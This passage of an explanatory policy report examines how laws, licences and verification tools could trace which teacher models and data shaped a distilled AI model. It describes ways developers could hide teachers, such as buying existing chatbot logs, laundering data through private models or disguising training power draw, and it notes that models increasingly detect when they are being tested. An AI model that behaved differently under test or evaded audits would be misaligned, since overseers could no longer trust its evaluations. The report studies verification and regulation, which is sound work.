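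Egret's developer would learn the least, because it could read the whole summary without finding out that Tern had trained on Egret's answers. If company C had paid the broker to question Egret, the conversations would count as synthetic data created on company C's behalf, and company C would have to name Egret in section 2.5. Because the conversations already existed when company C bought them, they go in section 2.2.2, where company C only has to describe the type of content and can leave out the dataset's name unless it is publicly known. A developer who wants to hide a teacher therefore has a reason to buy existing logs.

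### Whether a teacher's computing power counts

The EU places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models, including assessing and reducing serious risks. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains how much of a teacher's work counts towards the student's total:

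| Computing power spent on | Does it count towards the student's total? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Yes, including any data the developer then discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Training a reward model that scores the student's answers | No |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the student starts from | Yes |

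Suppose Tern has 70 billion weights. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Suppose also that Tern-Max has a trillion weights and generated a trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If company C had kept only one in ten of the texts Tern-Max generated, it would have to count ten times as many operations for generation.

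But if company C published the synthetic text, the total would fall back to 8.4 × 10²⁴, even though Tern would be the same model. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If Tern-Max had also trained on 20 trillion tokens, its own training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 12 times the threshold, and none of them would count towards Tern's total.

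These rules measure computing power and don't require company C to publish anything about its teachers. They are also awkward to apply to Heron, because company C doesn't know how many weights Heron has. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent, but a guess about a rival's model could easily be off by more.

### California's yes-or-no question

California's rule covers more developers but requires less about teachers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public to post a summary of its training data on their website. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. A modification, such as fine-tuning, is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. Company B could therefore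 have to post a summary in California for a fine-tuned model that would not need one in the EU.

The law lists twelve topics, the last of which is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". The developer may explain what the synthetic data was for, but doesn't have to. Nothing on the list requires the developer to name a generator or disclose anything about what it was trained on.

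The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Company A's repair guides fit this definition well if the manual was the seed. Ordinary distillation fits less well, because a teacher's answer to a question doesn't need to resemble the question. A developer that used a rival's model only to grade answers could plausibly say it did not use synthetic data generation.

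California's wording goes further than the EU's on purchased data. The summary must include "the sources or owners of the datasets" and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Under a strict reading, company C would have to name the broker, and Egret's developer could then ask the broker where it got the conversations. But the law calls for only a "high-level summary", and developers have so far kept their summaries general.

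OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems together in a few paragraphs. Its only disclosure about teachers or synthetic data is the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) gives slightly more detail, listing datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data" among the company's own. The word "distilled" suggests a teacher model, but the description doesn't identify one. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their summaries on OpenAI's and Anthropic's early ones, so short disclosures may become the norm.

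The law has no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. xAI is trying to block enforcement entirely. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

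The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The same question would arise if California asked companies to name their teacher models, since a company's choice of teacher is arguably a more valuable secret than its use of web pages. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

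### Distilled models in New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law the legislature passed in June 2025, treated distillation as a cheap way to make a powerful model. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's output, so a student model trained only on the teacher's text could qualify.

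This provision covered a student of a frontier model, but not a student of that student, unless the second student met the main definition itself. The Act also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It required safety plans and reports of serious incidents but did not require developers to publish anything about training data, so it would not have helped the publisher of the freezer manual.

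Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They were based on California's frontier safety law, SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and has no separate clause for distilled models. Under that definition, a $5 million student model distilled from the world's most capable model would usually fall outside the law.

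### Terms of service and licences

A provider's terms of service can forbid distillation, but people outside the contract can't learn from them whether it happened. Only customers who break the terms have any distillation to disclose, and they have a strong reason to hide it.

Even a customer who obeys the terms may be able to use a model's output indirectly. OpenAI's business terms have exempted models that mainly classify or organise data from their ban on competing models, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. A company could train such a classifier on GPT's judgments and then use it to choose training data for another model, which can be enough to pass on one of GPT's preferences. Whether the terms allow this second use depends on how broadly a court reads the ban.

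Licences for downloadable models have sometimes required a visible label. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' output to improve any other language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta began to allow this, but required developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's output to start the model's name with "Llama". This is a simple form of disclosure because the model's name identifies its teacher.

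The label may disappear after one step, though. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch on Llama's answers, names it "Llama-Wren" and sells access to it. Another developer then trains a third model on Llama-Wren's answers. Llama-Wren contains none of Meta's weights, so the second developer could argue that they never used Llama or its output and can choose any name.

Some developers put more information in a model's name than any licence requires. "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B" identifies both the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and the Llama model the student started from, although it doesn't put "Llama" first. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation and doesn't require a distilled model's name to mention R1.

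The table shows how far back each rule would reach from Tern.

| Rule | What it would require of company C | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Heron's name, a description of Tern-Max's data, and the type of content in the purchased dataset | One step for Heron, or more if the linked summaries exist; two for Tern-Max; it never identifies Egret |
| EU compute guidelines | An estimate that includes the generation of non-public synthetic data | One step, without the teachers' own training |
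| California's AB 2013 | "Yes" to synthetic data and, on a strict reading, the broker's name | To the broker, but not to any teacher |
| RAISE Act as passed | Safety duties, if company C is large enough, Heron is a frontier model and Tern's computing cost over $5 million | One step |
| Terms of service | No disclosure, but no training on the output if company C accepted the terms and Tern competes with the teacher | One step |
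| Llama 3.1 licence, if Heron were a Llama model | A name that starts with "Llama" | One step |

### What developers have published in the EU

OpenAI's California disclosures don't name the models that generated its synthetic data, but its EU disclosures name several. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among them. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 in turn lists GPT-5.4, so readers can trace the synthetic data at least one step beyond the first teacher.

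The earlier summaries soon become difficult to trace. OpenAI doesn't link to them, and both lists begin with "including", so they may be incomplete. The Astra summary also doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it means. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, has a summary for the version called Luna but none for Sol or Terra. It also has one for GPT-5.4 Nano, but none listed simply as GPT-5.4.

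Both OpenAI summaries also mention "specialized internal and third-party models" in an identical paragraph. The paragraph gives the models' purposes, such as producing examples for coding and reasoning, but not their training data. The form requires the name of any third-party model that is on the market. If none is, it still requires a general description of the training data where OpenAI knows it and readers need it. Neither summary names any of these models, so someone who suspects that their work reached GPT-6 Astra through one of them doesn't know which models to investigate.

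Vague answers like OpenAI's are common. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most summaries lacked the detail the Commission asks for and their wording on synthetic data was often ambiguous. None listed the specific websites the provider had crawled, although the form requires the most important ones.

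By early December the index contained 80 summaries, and the researchers had been unable to find summaries for another 46 models that they believe need them. Their highest grades went mostly to smaller and more open developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. The grades are for whole summaries, so a good grade doesn't prove that a developer named all its teachers. The index also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply.

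Of the seven Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in September, only MiniMax and DeepSeek have a summary in the index. The others may need one only for models they have put on the EU market. DeepSeek promises in its V4 model card that its use of data stays "within a legal and compliant framework", but outsiders can't verify this.

A company that had secretly distilled Claude would publish evidence that it had broken Anthropic's terms if it named Claude in section 2.5. It could leave Claude out, and would then risk a fine only if the AI Office could discover the omission.

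## What a declaration of full lineage would have to contain

None of these rules follows a model's teachers all the way back. A rule that did would need an exact definition of lineage. Let D(M) be the data on which a developer trained model M directly, and P(M) the models that shaped M, such as its teachers. The full lineage is then

L(M) = D(M) ∪ L(N₁) ∪ L(N₂) ∪ …

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the models in P(M), and ∪ means "together with". An auditor lists M's own data, does the same for each model in P(M), and continues until every branch ends in a model without teachers. The process always ends, because no model can learn from one that didn't exist yet. When a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, its earlier versions count as the same model.

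In the freezer example, the manual is in L(B) because P(B) contains company A's model. Checking a ban against D(B) alone misses the manual, since it isn't in that set.

The same check also flags models that gained nothing from the prohibited data. Dubiński's Nemotron student trained on text from a teacher that had learned to count letters, but it counted them no better than its control. If the letter-counting exercises had been prohibited, they would still be in that student's lineage. A complete lineage would therefore clear company B's model if the manual were absent, but finding the manual there would show only that something from it could have reached the model.

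The definition has a hole, though. Suppose company A never trained on the manual but pasted its pages into the prompt of a clean model, which then wrote the guides. The manual would be in nobody's training data. A declaration therefore also has to cover S(M), the source documents that generators read while they produced M's training data:

L(M) = D(M) ∪ S(M) ∪ L(N₁) ∪ L(N₂) ∪ …

S(M) should include documents that a developer or its contractor gives to hired writers. Otherwise it would omit the Westlaw headnotes in the *Ross* case, because people, not a model, turned them into training questions. S(M) has to leave out whatever else the writers have read, because nobody could list it all.

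### Which models to include

A sensible test is whether a model supplied M's starting weights, its training text, or a score or choice that training used.

| What the model did for M | Include it in P(M)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the starting weights | Yes | M may keep anything those weights hold |
| Wrote training text or supplied token probabilities | Yes | This is ordinary distillation |
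| Rewrote, translated or transcribed documents | Yes, with the documents in S(M) | Both the model and the documents can add content |
| Kept or discarded training examples | Yes | Selection alone can pass on a preference |
| Graded answers or served as a reward model | Yes | The scores steer training even if the developer deletes them |
| Tested a few finished versions so that staff could pick one | No | The choice carries almost no information |
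| Helped staff write the training software | No, unless it also wrote training tasks | Its text is not training data |

Whether to include filters is the hardest decision. Each choice to keep or discard a page carries at most one bit, but a filter that sorts ten billion pages can carry up to ten billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. By comparison, picking one of eight finished versions carries three bits. Most filters only remove spam, and tracing their origins would be tedious and add little. But a developer can train a filter on a rival's judgments, and exempting filters would hide that use.

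Including judge models in the declaration is practical. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows that NVIDIA released the reward model it used to train its own model from preferences, along with several synthetic datasets.

For each model in P(M), a useful declaration would give the exact version, what the developer used it for, the dates, the amount of text or number of judgments, how the developer got access, and where to find that model's own declaration. The closest existing template is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) bill of materials for AI, a list of the components that went into a system. The entry for a model covers its lineage, including models "used for distillation or finetuning", and the entry for a dataset covers how any synthetic data was made and which filtering or labelling tools the developer used. The template is voluntary, and its examples don't mention judges or reward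 models.

Filling in such a template also guarantees little. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports on bills of materials generated for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. It warns developers not to treat the existence of a bill as evidence that it is complete.

### How fast the list grows

Suppose every model has three teachers that appear nowhere else in the lineage. Over five generations, the declaration needs

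3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 entries

and a sixth generation would bring it to 1,092. With k new teachers per model over g generations, the total is k(kᵍ − 1)/(k − 1).

Real lineages overlap, so the lists should be shorter once an auditor merges the repeats. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for 83 popular collections of fine-tuning data. Language-model agents read documentation, papers and blog posts to find each collection's sources, then the sources of those sources. The resulting map has 430 datasets and 971 links between them. Mathematics data had the longest chains, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general data. The map omits undocumented sources.

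Even so, the map showed that one mathematics collection, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95 percent of the questions in the Omni-Math benchmark. Its creators had inherited the questions from other datasets rather than including the benchmark themselves.

Chains through models are just as easy to find. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training its model partly on a dataset that NVIDIA generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The dataset carries a caveat that anyone who releases a model trained on it must follow parts of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, so licence terms already extend to models trained on another model's output. A full lineage would also include everything Alibaba and DeepSeek used to train the generators, which neither company has fully disclosed.

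A long list is less of a problem if no single developer has to write all of it. Each developer could declare three teachers and link to their declarations, and software could assemble the rest. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) allows this for ordinary software, as long as the recipient can open every linked document. The volume of records shouldn't be an obstacle either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used records of parent and child models to arrange the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face into family trees. Those trees start from base models, but a lineage declaration would also have to include the teachers.

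### Gaps in the record

A developer who distils a closed commercial model can name the model but not the data it was trained on. CISA's guidance on software bills of materials handles such gaps sensibly. Whoever writes the bill must state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, and recipients may consider the bill incomplete if the writer withholds essential details.

Under that rule, the answer to "Is the manual in this model's lineage?" is "yes" if any branch contains the manual, "no" only if every branch is complete and free of it, and "unknown" otherwise. Unknowns would be very common. If 99 percent of entries had complete records and the gaps were independent, a lineage of 363 entries would be complete only 2.6 percent of the time (0.99³⁶³). With 40 distinct models after merging, it would be complete 67 percent of the time.

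A regulator would have to decide how to treat an entry of "unknown". Accepting it would give developers a reason to choose teachers whose owners keep their records secret, but rejecting it would make nearly every commercial teacher unusable. Instead, the teacher's owner could file its records confidentially with a regulator or an independent body, which would answer specific questions about them. The publisher could then learn whether a teacher was trained on the freezer manual without seeing the rest of the records. This only works if the regulator has some power over the owner.

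Confidential filing would also address much of the objection about trade secrets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends "binding" a dataset to a model's record instead of exposing it. The record contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The data stays private, but in a dispute the developer has to produce the file that matches. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a stronger method, a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince a user that a model came from an authorised dataset without revealing the data or the weights. If a teacher model generated that dataset, however, the proof does not cover what the teacher learned from.

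No developer could name all the models behind the AI-written text in a web crawl, so it seems reasonable to let developers declare the crawl, its date and an estimate of how much of the text is synthetic instead. But company A could exploit this exemption by posting its guides on a website for company B to crawl. The exemption should apply only if the developer did not arrange for the text to be there and had no good reason to know which model wrote it.

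For purchased data, the seller could supply the same entries a developer would and guarantee them in the contract. Without those entries, the buyer would have to write "unknown". This would help with resold chatbot logs, provided the declaration also stated how the seller obtained the logs.

Some gaps in lineage are permanent because developers of older models may no longer have the records. Li and colleagues stopped tracing at datasets released before 2020, and a rule could likewise require only the name of any model released before a certain date. But Niklaus and colleagues found that small generators are good enough for most rewriting, so an old, exempt model could be used to rewrite prohibited documents for years. The exemption should therefore cover only the exact old weights, identified by their hash, and developers should still have to list the documents they put in the prompts.

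### Where to stop

A cut-off by share would shorten the list considerably. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, lists the datasets used to train its model and their shares of the training tokens. Six of them are synthetic code collections from NVIDIA, with shares between 0.2 and 1.8 percent. A 1 percent cut-off would drop four of the six, including one that NVIDIA labels "student-teacher". Those four supplied about 400 billion tokens in total.

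Small amounts of data matter most in fine-tuning. The o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers used would be a negligible share of the total if counted with trillions of tokens of pre-training text. If a rule has a share cut-off at all, it should therefore apply to each stage of training separately. The freezer manual would probably fall below even that cut-off.

A limit on how many steps a declaration must trace back is worse, because a developer can get past it by adding private models. In the 2024 laundering experiments, the fifth BERT student in the chain did almost as well on GPQA as the first, so a three-step limit would have let a developer hide the test questions with little loss in score. Steps through models that a developer or its partners control shouldn't count towards any limit.

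There is one mathematically principled place to stop. Differential privacy is a way of adding randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its simplest form, it guarantees that

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee survives whatever anyone does with the result later. As *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains, people can therefore train any model on synthetic data produced this way, although other uses of the original records aren't covered. The guide recommends keeping track of which datasets came from which private source.

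This would suit personal data well. It is less helpful if the same fact appears in many records, since with ten copies the factor grows from e to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It is unsuitable for dangerous science, because a generator could protect each individual paper about a virus and still learn what all the papers have in common.

### Checking the declared training data

A false declaration can be as tidy as a true one, so someone has to compare it with the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this problem proof-of-training-data: convincing an outside verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

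1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into one number, the seed. Public software uses the seed to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint. The verifier later receives the data, the training code and all the checkpoints.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data that supposedly came just before it.
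4. The verifier repeats the training between a few checkpoints and compares the results.

The seed prevents a kind of forgery in which a developer trains a model on forbidden data and afterwards designs innocent-looking examples that would push a fresh model towards the same weights. With the seed, changing even one example reshuffles the whole training order, so the developer can't know what the weights will be when the model trains on a given example.

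The memory test relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in GPT-2 and a family of models called Pythia. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

On average, this peaks at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the item and then fades. Checking 1 percent of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints. The hashing and memory tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training, not counting any steps the verifier repeats.

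Extra data is harder to catch than false data, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of items it doesn't know about. In one experiment, the researchers added undeclared code equal to 5 percent of the data in a single segment of training. The memory test showed nothing unusual, but repeating the segment with only the declared data exposed the addition by producing different weights. The verifier has to pick the right segment, though. Repeating two of 18 segments at random has an 11 percent chance of finding a falsely declared one if there is only one, and a 76 percent chance if there are nine. Unusually large changes between checkpoints can point to suspicious segments, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection. They say the method can't yet detect copyright violations, so it couldn't be used to catch the copying of a single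 document such as a freezer manual.

It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts. This seriously limits its ability to detect rival models used as judges.

A simpler arrangement is to have a neutral platform run the training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes one that hashes the datasets and base model and signs the record itself, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. The record covers only that training step, not the earlier history of the datasets or base model.

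### Checking the generator

Even perfect proof that company B trained on the guides would confirm only D(B). Verifying the next link in the lineage requires evidence that the declared teacher generated them. Without that evidence, company A could show inspectors a clean model with faultless records when the guides actually came from another model trained on the manual.

Signed generation logs could show that the declared model generated the texts. For each text, the generator's operator records the prompt, the output, the hash of the weights and the random numbers used to pick tokens. A verifier then regenerates a random sample of the texts with the declared weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which the provider also stores hashes of intermediate results inside the model. The customer recomputes selected parts in a protected area of a processor,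 and a substituted model would give results that don't match.

If a share f of the logged texts came from another model, a sample of n exposes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 300 guides would detect a 1 percent substitution 95 percent of the time. If only 20 of the 200,000 guides came from the hidden model, the sample would detect the substitution 3 percent of the time.

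The logs must include the texts that the operator discarded. Otherwise, a hidden model could select from truthfully declared outputs, and the selection would transmit the hidden model's preferences even though every text in the final dataset would pass the check. The operator would also have to declare the selection program so that the verifier could rerun it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in a scheme for checking compliance with treaties between states. It suggests that a developer could account for synthetic data by providing the program that generated it, though this may require another level of auditing. It also suggests requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference (running a trained model), which is essentially the recursive step in L(M). However, the scheme covers computing on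 thousands of chips over several months, and a launderer may need far less.

### Accounting for the computing power

Treaty inspectors could also compare the work a data centre declares with the work it does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data that enters or leaves, so that the operator can later show that its declared jobs match the traffic. This would record the hash of any synthetic text brought into the data centre, but the hash would not show which model generated the text.

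Other researchers are trying to do this by measuring power draw. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data centres that claimed to be running only inference. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. An operator who drastically varied the work in each cycle could hide most five-minute stretches, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

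That could expose a teacher model while it is being trained at a monitored site. Once trained, the teacher generates synthetic data through inference, which the operator has already declared as its activity. To distinguish this from other inference, an inspector would have to know who the text was for.

A detector can learn what the declared jobs look like and flag anything else. The one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) flagged every group of disguised training runs, but its alarm was also on 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Good declarations make power measurements more useful. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the worst-case estimate of how much computing an operator could hide fell by about 70 percent if the verifier could repeat the declared work on its own hardware.

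An inspector could hardly overlook the 2 × 10²⁴ operations that Tern-Max needed to generate its text, if it ran at a monitored site. But if company A's model has 8 billion weights, the freezer guides need only

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes clusters of about eight high-end chips as effectively undetectable. Researchers have used clusters of this size for projects of around 10²¹ operations. The guides would take about a six-hundredth as many operations.

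### When the teacher is secret

If a developer trains a teacher model in a building that inspectors don't know about, copies its output onto a drive and declares the text as contractors' work, every check described so far has the same weakness.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed commitment | Nobody has changed the files since a certain date | The secret teacher's text was in the files from the start |
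| Proof-of-training-data | The declared data probably produced the student | The student really did train on that data, so it passes |
| Repeating sampled training steps | Those steps are genuine | The same text leads to the same weights, whoever wrote it |
| Signed generation logs | The declared generator wrote the logged texts | The developer never logs the secret teacher's text |
| Compute accounting | A known data centre did no large undeclared work | The work happened elsewhere, or was too small to notice |

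An inspector could run a detector for AI-written text over the training data, as Scher suggests for rules that limit synthetic data. A positive result would cast doubt on the story about contractors but would not identify the teacher model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a treaty that restricts AI research, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would probably be the most effective way to find covert projects. The US securities regulator has a programme that offers one model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

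How well this works depends on how many people know. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of speaking up, the chance of exposure is 92 percent for a project with 50 insiders and 14 percent for one with three, which may well be enough people to launder a single dataset.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspections of data centres can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. But inspectors need to know where the data centre is, and states would hardly agree to such inspections over copyright.

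### Full lineage, a shorter declaration or capability tests

The best argument for full lineage is that a launderer can evade any rule that stops at a fixed depth by putting enough private models in between the prohibited data and the final model. Cybersecurity agencies have accepted this reasoning for software. CISA's guidance on software bills of materials covers the components of components with "no minimum depth", because a flaw buried deep in a program can be as harmful as one near the surface. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026), CISA wrote in 2023 that these bills should also cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. If records were linked, each developer would have little paperwork, and everyone further down the chain would benefit. The creators of Caco-1.3M, for example,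 could have found out about the benchmark questions before publishing.

A model's lineage is harder to check than a list of software components. A component left off the list is usually still in the program, where a scanner may find it. A teacher model leaves no file in its student, and as the attribution tests show, any trace in the student's behaviour is often too faint or ambiguous to identify the teacher. A full declaration would therefore depend on honesty at every step, including from companies that have never dealt with the final developer.

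A shorter declaration would hold developers responsible only for what they can know: their data, the documents in their prompts, the models in P(M) and how they got access to each. If every teacher's developer published one too, readers could reconstruct the full lineage by following the declarations from model to model. The two proposals differ mainly when a teacher is exempt, foreign or private. For private teachers, a rule could require developers to trace the lineage back through any model that they or their partners control, until they reach one with its own published declaration. Company C would then have to list the freezer manual behind Tern-Max, however many internal models it had put in between. A lie about one's own files is also easier to prove than a mistake about somebody else's, since a single email or server log may be enough.

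Supporters of capability tests can reply that for some rules, it hardly matters where a model's knowledge came from. A model that can help someone make a virus more dangerous poses much the same risk whether it learned how from a paper, a teacher model or its own reasoning. A test needs no cooperation from other developers, takes no more work when the lineage is long, and works even if the teacher model was secret.

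But tests can't show that an ability is absent. Scher notes that researchers can't yet put an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. An unexplained jump in ability would therefore justify an investigation but not a verdict. Testers would also have to fine-tune the model, since Lee's work with bilingual models showed that suppressed knowledge can return quickly even when questions alone find nothing. Copyright, privacy and contract claims depend on what a model learned from, which tests of ability can't establish, because two models may be equally good at repairing freezers even if only one learned anything from the manual.

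The choice should therefore depend on what a rule protects. For dangerous knowledge, a rule should rely mainly on capability tests, with a declaration to help explain a surprising result. Benchmark organisers can mostly avoid the problem by using new questions. Full lineage with inspections is probably justified only under a treaty that covers a few very large models. For copyright, licences and personal data, the shorter declaration seems the best trade-off. It would require company B to name the guides and company A's model, and company A would have to list the manual or lie about it.
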